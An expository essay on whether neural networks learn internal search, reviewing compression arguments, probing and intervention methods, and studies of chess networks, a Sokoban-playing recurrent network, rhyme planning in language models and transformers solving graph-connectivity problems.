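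*What environment properties select agents for world modeling* makes a similar argument about memory. A system can respond to a new situation by blending the responses it learned for similar ones. But limited memory lets it store only a small set of examples, so this fails when the best response can't be interpolated from them.

The argument is at its strongest when the rules themselves are new each time. Imagine a game with one counter on a row of numbered squares. A rule sheet lists the permitted moves, all of which go to lower numbers, and a player who can't move loses. Suppose the sheet permits 1→0, 2→1, 3→0, 3→2, 4→1 and 4→2. A player can work upward from 0:

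1. Square 0 has no moves, so it is lost for the player to move.
2. Square 1 is won, because its player can move to 0.
3. Square 2 is lost, because its only move gives the opponent square 1.
4. Square 3 is won by moving to 0 (or 2).
5. Square 4 is won by moving to 2.

If we add the move 2→0, square 2 becomes won. Both moves from square 4 then give the opponent a won square, so square 4 changes from won to lost.

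With 20 squares there are 190 possible moves and so 2¹⁹⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷, possible rule sheets. No feasible table could store an answer for each. The sheets are arbitrary, so they share no regularity like the one behind Nim that a special rule could exploit. But a few lines of code can label each square as won or lost for the player to move, then choose a move to a lost square. This counts as internal search, because the program compares the available moves by where they lead. A small system that played perfectly on random sheets it had never seen would probably be doing something similar.

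Even here the classification is not entirely clear-cut. Each label follows from lower ones by a fixed rule (a square is won unless all its moves lead to won squares), so most of the work is the same as evaluating a circuit gate by gate. Arguably, only the final choice among moves is a search.

The argument weakens as the tasks become less arbitrary. Compression favors search over memorizing, but not necessarily over other compact methods. Suppose a general search program takes 10,000 bits and a special rule for each game takes 500. For a system that plays ten games, the rules take only 5,000 bits in total, and search becomes the shorter option only beyond twenty games. If some games share a rule, the threshold is higher. The comparison depends on how many distinct kinds of problem the system has to solve, which can be far smaller than the number of inputs.

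Although a limit on size alone favors search, a limit on run time can favor a rule or a set of heuristics. A minimax program for Nim is short however large the heaps are, but with heaps of about a million counters it might have to score 10¹⁸ positions. A single forward pass is limited in both size and time, so a mixture of a little lookahead and learned judgments for the rest seems more likely than either alone.

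We also can't assume that training finds the most compact method available. For example, there are 501,501 additions of two whole numbers whose sum is at most 1,000, and storing all the answers takes about 5 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the complete table would fit into less than 0.02 percent of Llama3-8B's parameters. The schoolbook method of carrying would take far less space. The model had room for either method, but on Nikankin and colleagues' account, training produced a collection of overlapping heuristics that still gets some answers wrong.

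## What researchers find inside trained networks

Limits on size can rule out a complete table, and varied tasks can make search more likely, but researchers have to examine a particular network to find out which method it uses. They read its internal states, change those states and watch the output, or vary how much computation it can do. Each kind of evidence can be misleading. This is easiest to see in programs whose workings we already know.

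### Probes, interventions and extra computation

A *probe* is a simple model, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's *activations* (the numbers its layers compute for a given input). If a probe can predict a chess network's later moves, the activations contain information about those moves in a form that is easy to extract, but the network may not use it. Suppose a programmer adds a comment to each row of the tic-tac-toe table, recording how the game would continue under good play. A probe could extract future moves from the matching row, although the program uses only the first of them. A powerful probe might also compute the moves itself, so researchers often compare it with the same probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters.

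An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change an activation, for example by patching, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic, and see whether the output changes. Editing the comments in the tic-tac-toe table would change none of its moves, so an intervention would show that the table doesn't use them, which the probe did not. But a change in the output doesn't show where the information came from. The version of the minimax program that compares stored scores would play a different move if someone edited a score, even though it no longer looks ahead. Interventions can also put a network into states that no real input produces. And an intervention may have no effect because other parts of the network carry the same information.

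Extra computation should help a system that searches, because the system can examine more candidates, but it shouldn't help a lookup table. It also helps other step-by-step methods. A network that does long multiplication may need more steps for longer numbers, even though it never compares candidates. So a gain from extra computation is evidence against a lookup table, but it can't distinguish search from a long calculation. The evidence for search is most convincing when all three tests support it: a probe finds what looks like a candidate plan, editing the plan changes the action, and extra steps improve the plan.

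### A chess network without a search program

Strong chess programs have traditionally relied on search, so a network that plays well without a search program is a natural test case. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate the judgments of Stockfish 16, a leading search-based engine. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the player's chance of winning. Producing the resulting 15.3 billion examples would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing. The transformer learned to predict which of 128 equal ranges each estimate fell into.

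On each turn, a small program runs the network once for each legal move (typically about 30) and plays the move with the highest predicted value. The system reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in 174 games of blitz (a fast form of chess) against people on Lichess. Its rating against other programs was much lower. The table compares it with Stockfish and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a tree search with a network. The *policy network* is the part of Leela that proposes moves.

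| System | Lichess rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's policy network alone | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela with tree search | 2620 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2713 | 99.8% |

Retrieval can't explain these results. Storing a separate 7-bit answer for each of the 15.3 billion examples would take about 107 billion bits, and at the measured rate of 3.6 bits per parameter the network holds about 1 billion. Even a complete record of the training data would have been little help with the puzzles, because only 1.33 percent of their starting positions appeared in it. (For test positions from ordinary games the share was 14.7 percent, mostly because openings repeat.)

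Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between people and bots. People tend to resign lost games, while bots play on. Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may exploit more reliably than people do. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that a single blunder per game could explain most of its losses to bots.

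The network also has trouble finishing won games. The training data counted every forced checkmate as a 100 percent chance of winning, so the network often can't tell a quick win from a slow one and may switch between plans. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network scored all of its top five moves above 99 percent and Stockfish agreed. The rated system could therefore use Stockfish's search once it was clearly winning.

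### What "without search" leaves open

Ruoss and colleagues claim only that their system uses no *explicit* search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes the method as a value lookup one move ahead. Chess programmers usually use "search" to mean building a tree of future positions, which the surrounding program doesn't do. By the definition used here, the system as a whole still searches one move deep, since it generates every legal move, scores each one and picks the best.

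When the network scores a move, it might combine rules of thumb about the position, or it might follow some lines of play and score how they end. The training data doesn't determine which method it uses, because the data contains only the results of Stockfish's searches, and either method could approximate them.

The researchers also varied the number of layers in smaller networks while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Networks with 4, 8 and 16 layers solved 40.5, 79.5 and 81.3 percent of the puzzles, and 32 layers did no better than 8. They note that a transformer might carry out a search over successive layers. That would fit the gain from 4 to 16 layers, but so would any other calculation in several stages. A network with 2 layers solved 54.7 percent, more than the one with 4, so something other than depth also affected the results.

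Researchers can also test for search by changing the game, because a program that works out consequences should depend less on familiar positions. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. A version of the network with 9 million parameters had a rating of 2054 at ordinary chess and 1539 at Chess960.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar but much weaker network, which outputs a move directly and has a Lichess rating of about 1550. They removed every training position in which a player had extra pieces, such as a second queen or two bishops on the same color. The network still made legal moves on about 97 percent of boards with extra pieces, and on 90 percent of boards with up to 15 white knights. So what it had learned about how pieces move carried over to boards unlike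 any it had seen.

Its judgment of which moves are good carried over less well. On the boards full of knights, it chose Stockfish's top move only 2 percent of the time. In tournaments against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six at ordinary chess but fifth at Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish handles Chess960 better because it searches for the best move the same way in both games.

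The decline suggests that the network relied partly on familiar patterns, but it isn't strong evidence against internal search. A search that scores its final positions using learned judgments would also get worse when those positions were unfamiliar. The network came last at Horde, where White has only pawns and Black must capture them all. But it had trained only on ordinary chess, and its input contained no sign that the goal had changed, so a network that searched for checkmate could also have failed.

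### Signs of look-ahead in Leela

More direct evidence comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which examines Leela's policy network without its tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it chooses a move in one forward pass. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the activations on one square at a time.

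The researchers wanted positions where simple heuristics would fail. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

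The researchers made three kinds of intervention:

- *Patching a square.* They altered each board slightly, in a way that affected Leela's choice much more than the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original board but copied in its activations for one square from the altered board. Doing this in layer 10 to the square where the third move lands had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50 to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the first move's square, the most sensitive other square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 percent.
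- *Cutting one connection.* An attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this one connection to zero had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 18 percent, or more, in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect.
- *Hiding the consequences.* Some heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. The researchers blocked the information that left the third move's square through the heads for whichever piece would land there. In 60 percent of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move, this also had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 18 percent or more.

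The researchers also trained a probe that predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. The 92 percent figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line.

These results show that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They don't show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several. Leela could also be recognizing the whole combination as a familiar pattern, the way an experienced player might see "sacrifice on g6, mate on h4" at a glance. The third intervention makes a very simple version of this explanation unlikely, since it suggests that Leela computes what the piece could do from its new square, but a learned pattern could include that information too.

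### Does Leela compare different moves?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe was less accurate for later moves, and its accuracy for the seventh was low, though still better than on a random network. The effects depended strongly on the pattern of squares involved, and the important head in layer 12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate.

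Cruz then used 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves to test whether Leela compares lines. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Comparing the lines would have this effect, but a simpler explanation is that the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others. If two moves start at 50 percent and an intervention lowers the score of one by 1, the other rises to 73 percent.

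This doesn't rule out internal search, because a network could score all the moves in parallel and pick the highest-scoring one at that last step, as a minimax circuit would. It matters more whether each score depends on where that move leads. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't determine whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network, BT4. They trained simpler substitutes for its layers that break its activity into *features*, each of which responds to something fairly specific, such as an enemy rook's control of a square. For each of the network's top two moves, they found the 100 most influential features. On average, the two sets shared only about 13 features, and about 3 when the network strongly preferred one move.

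They call this "parallel reasoning". The finding fits a network that evaluates each candidate move separately, but the network's design may explain part of it. Leela scores each move using the squares where the piece starts and lands, so different moves would naturally depend on different features.

One of their examples also shows how far this is from a reliable search. White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8 percent and gives another move, a pawn capture, 35.8 percent. When the researchers edited the activations as if Black's rook defended h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3 percent, so the network's output does depend on whether h7 is defended. But removing White's pawn on g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the probability to 91.7 percent. A program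 that tried the capture and tested for checkmate would have found it with or without that pawn.

### Look-ahead that doesn't decide the move

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found a more general version of this problem in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move, as if the network had stopped there. Without its last two layers, the network had a tournament rating of 1356, compared with 2268 for the whole network. Stopping the network early is a way to vary its computation, but it may underrate the earlier layers because training never required them to produce a final answer.

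In many puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first after some earlier layer but not after the final one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", repeated the earlier tests on them, and still found signs of look-ahead. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles, and cutting the same connection in layer 12 made the correct move less likely. Yet the network played a different move, usually a quieter one instead of a sacrifice.

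Researchers suspected that the network's last layers favored safe moves too strongly. To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 in a direction that reduced the influence of the opponent's threats. The network then chose the right move in 71.7 percent of the "forgotten" puzzles, which it had solved at an earlier layer but not in its final output. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share it solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The recovered puzzles support the idea that a bias toward safe moves was overriding solutions the network had already found. But with the shift, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that it had not solved at any layer, so the shift did more than uncover existing solutions.

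Leela's policy network learns to match the moves that a tree search examines most, and that search would have put 93 percent of its weight on the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles. The training objective therefore didn't cause the forgetting. The network seems to have learned a preference that works in most games and applied it to positions where it fails.

The chess evidence suggests that Leela combines look-ahead with learned preferences. It uses information about some future moves and scores different moves partly by separate calculations, which together may amount to a limited internal search in some positions. But learned preferences also affect the scores and can outweigh the look-ahead. About half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, which a full minimax search of three moves would never miss.

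### Plans in Sokoban

The game Sokoban lets researchers watch a plan develop over several steps. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The network in these studies has three layers that run three times before each action, and it keeps its internal state between actions. It learned by trial and error, without a search program or a ready-made model of the game.

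In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which direction the player or a box would later move. They could control the network's later actions by editing its state to favor a different direction. They used hard levels that need long-term plans. They also found that extra computation before acting helped the network solve more levels, and that it had learned to pace in circles to gain time in difficult positions.

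In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues described how the network develops such plans. It extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares, and changes a route that turns out not to work. These plans emerged during training at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra steps. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of the process to particular connections, some of which extend a route from one square to the next. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, so an alternative can develop.

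This comes closer to the definition of internal search than anything found in Leela. The routes are candidate plans, the obstacles and marked squares provide a test, and the network replaces a route that fails. It does something like withdrawing from a dead end so that another path can take over, which wouldn't happen if signals simply spread through the level without comparing paths, as water spreads through a maze. The gains from extra steps would be weak evidence alone, because a recurrent network might need time to settle for many reasons. They are much more persuasive when researchers can also see the plan change during those steps and control the actions by editing it.

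### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models output one token at a time, but they may prepare for later ones. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended with "habit". When they inserted features for an unrelated word, the model could write a line that ended with that word.

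Later work distinguishes *forward planning*, in which the chosen word affects how the line ends, from *backward planning*, in which it also affects the words that lead up to the ending. *What's the plan?* (2026) argues that evidence of planning should include both, and reports such evidence for 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found weaker backward planning in the Qwen-3 family of models. The researchers steered the models toward a new rhyme. This worked with the larger models and also changed the middle of the line. The researchers then kept the new middle but stopped steering. If the new middle had prepared for the new rhyme, the models should have tended to finish with it. Instead, they returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the test included only couplets that the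 models had originally rhymed successfully, but it suggests that the new middle did little to prepare for the new ending.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls the activations at a token position "planning-compatible" if a probe can decode the coming rhyme much better there than at other positions. To count as a "causally active planning site", the position must also pass an intervention test, in which replacing its activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme redirects the model's rhyme.

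None of this requires internal search. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both candidates in the first example, but a model could retrieve several rhyming words and take the one with the strongest association. To show that the model searched, researchers would need evidence that it assessed how well a line could lead to each word and used that to choose between them.

### Transformers that search graphs

Researchers can use graph problems to compare a network's method with a known algorithm. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on an almost limitless supply of these problems. With suitable training data, the transformers learned to calculate, in parallel, the set of other points reachable from each point in the graph. Each layer enlarged these sets.

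Suppose one-way links form a chain of nine points from A to I. At first, the information stored at each point covers only the next point. If each layer adds the information stored at the points already covered, the distance covered grows from 1 link to 2, 4 and then 8, so three layers are enough to establish that A leads to I. If the network then chooses among A's links by checking which lead to the goal, it generates possibilities, tests them and selects by the result. This would count as internal search, even though the network never tries complete paths one by one.

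The transformers had more trouble learning the method as the graphs got larger, and neither adding parameters nor letting them write out the steps helped. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, where they prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can decide whether two points are connected as long as the graph's diameter (the longest of the shortest routes between connected points) is at most 3ᴸ, or 27 for three layers. Training graphs within this limit push the network toward the correct algorithm, while graphs with larger diameters push it toward a heuristic based on how many links each point has. When the researchers kept the training graphs within the limit, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact algorithm.

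On some graphs, a network can work out whether one point leads to another without searching for a route. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers were almost perfectly accurate on grids but generalized poorly on graphs made of separate chains. A likely reason is that positions on a grid are easy to represent with a few numbers. For example, if every link on a grid goes one step right or one step up, a point can reach any other point that is no further left and no lower. A network can check this by comparing coordinates, however long the route is, just as a Nim player can use a rule instead of looking ahead. Perfect answers on graph problems therefore don't show that a network searches.

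### From one target to general search

Planning toward one target is a weaker ability than comparing alternatives, and both are weaker than search that works across unrelated domains. The rhyme studies provide good evidence of a target, but not of a model comparing one line with another. The Sokoban network replaces one plan with another, but the connections that extend its plans encode how things move in Sokoban. Leela's attention heads likewise follow the moves of chess pieces, and researchers trained the graph transformers only on graphs.

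A general search procedure would have to work on tasks as different as choosing a chess move, planning a train route and making a school timetable, each with its own candidates and test of success. None of these studies tests for one. Language models are the obvious place to look, because one network handles all three tasks. They can write out a search, but *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found that they didn't use its deeper branches when choosing a move. Much stronger evidence of general search would be a single set of components that holds the candidates in all three tasks, where editing a candidate's score changes the model's choice in each.
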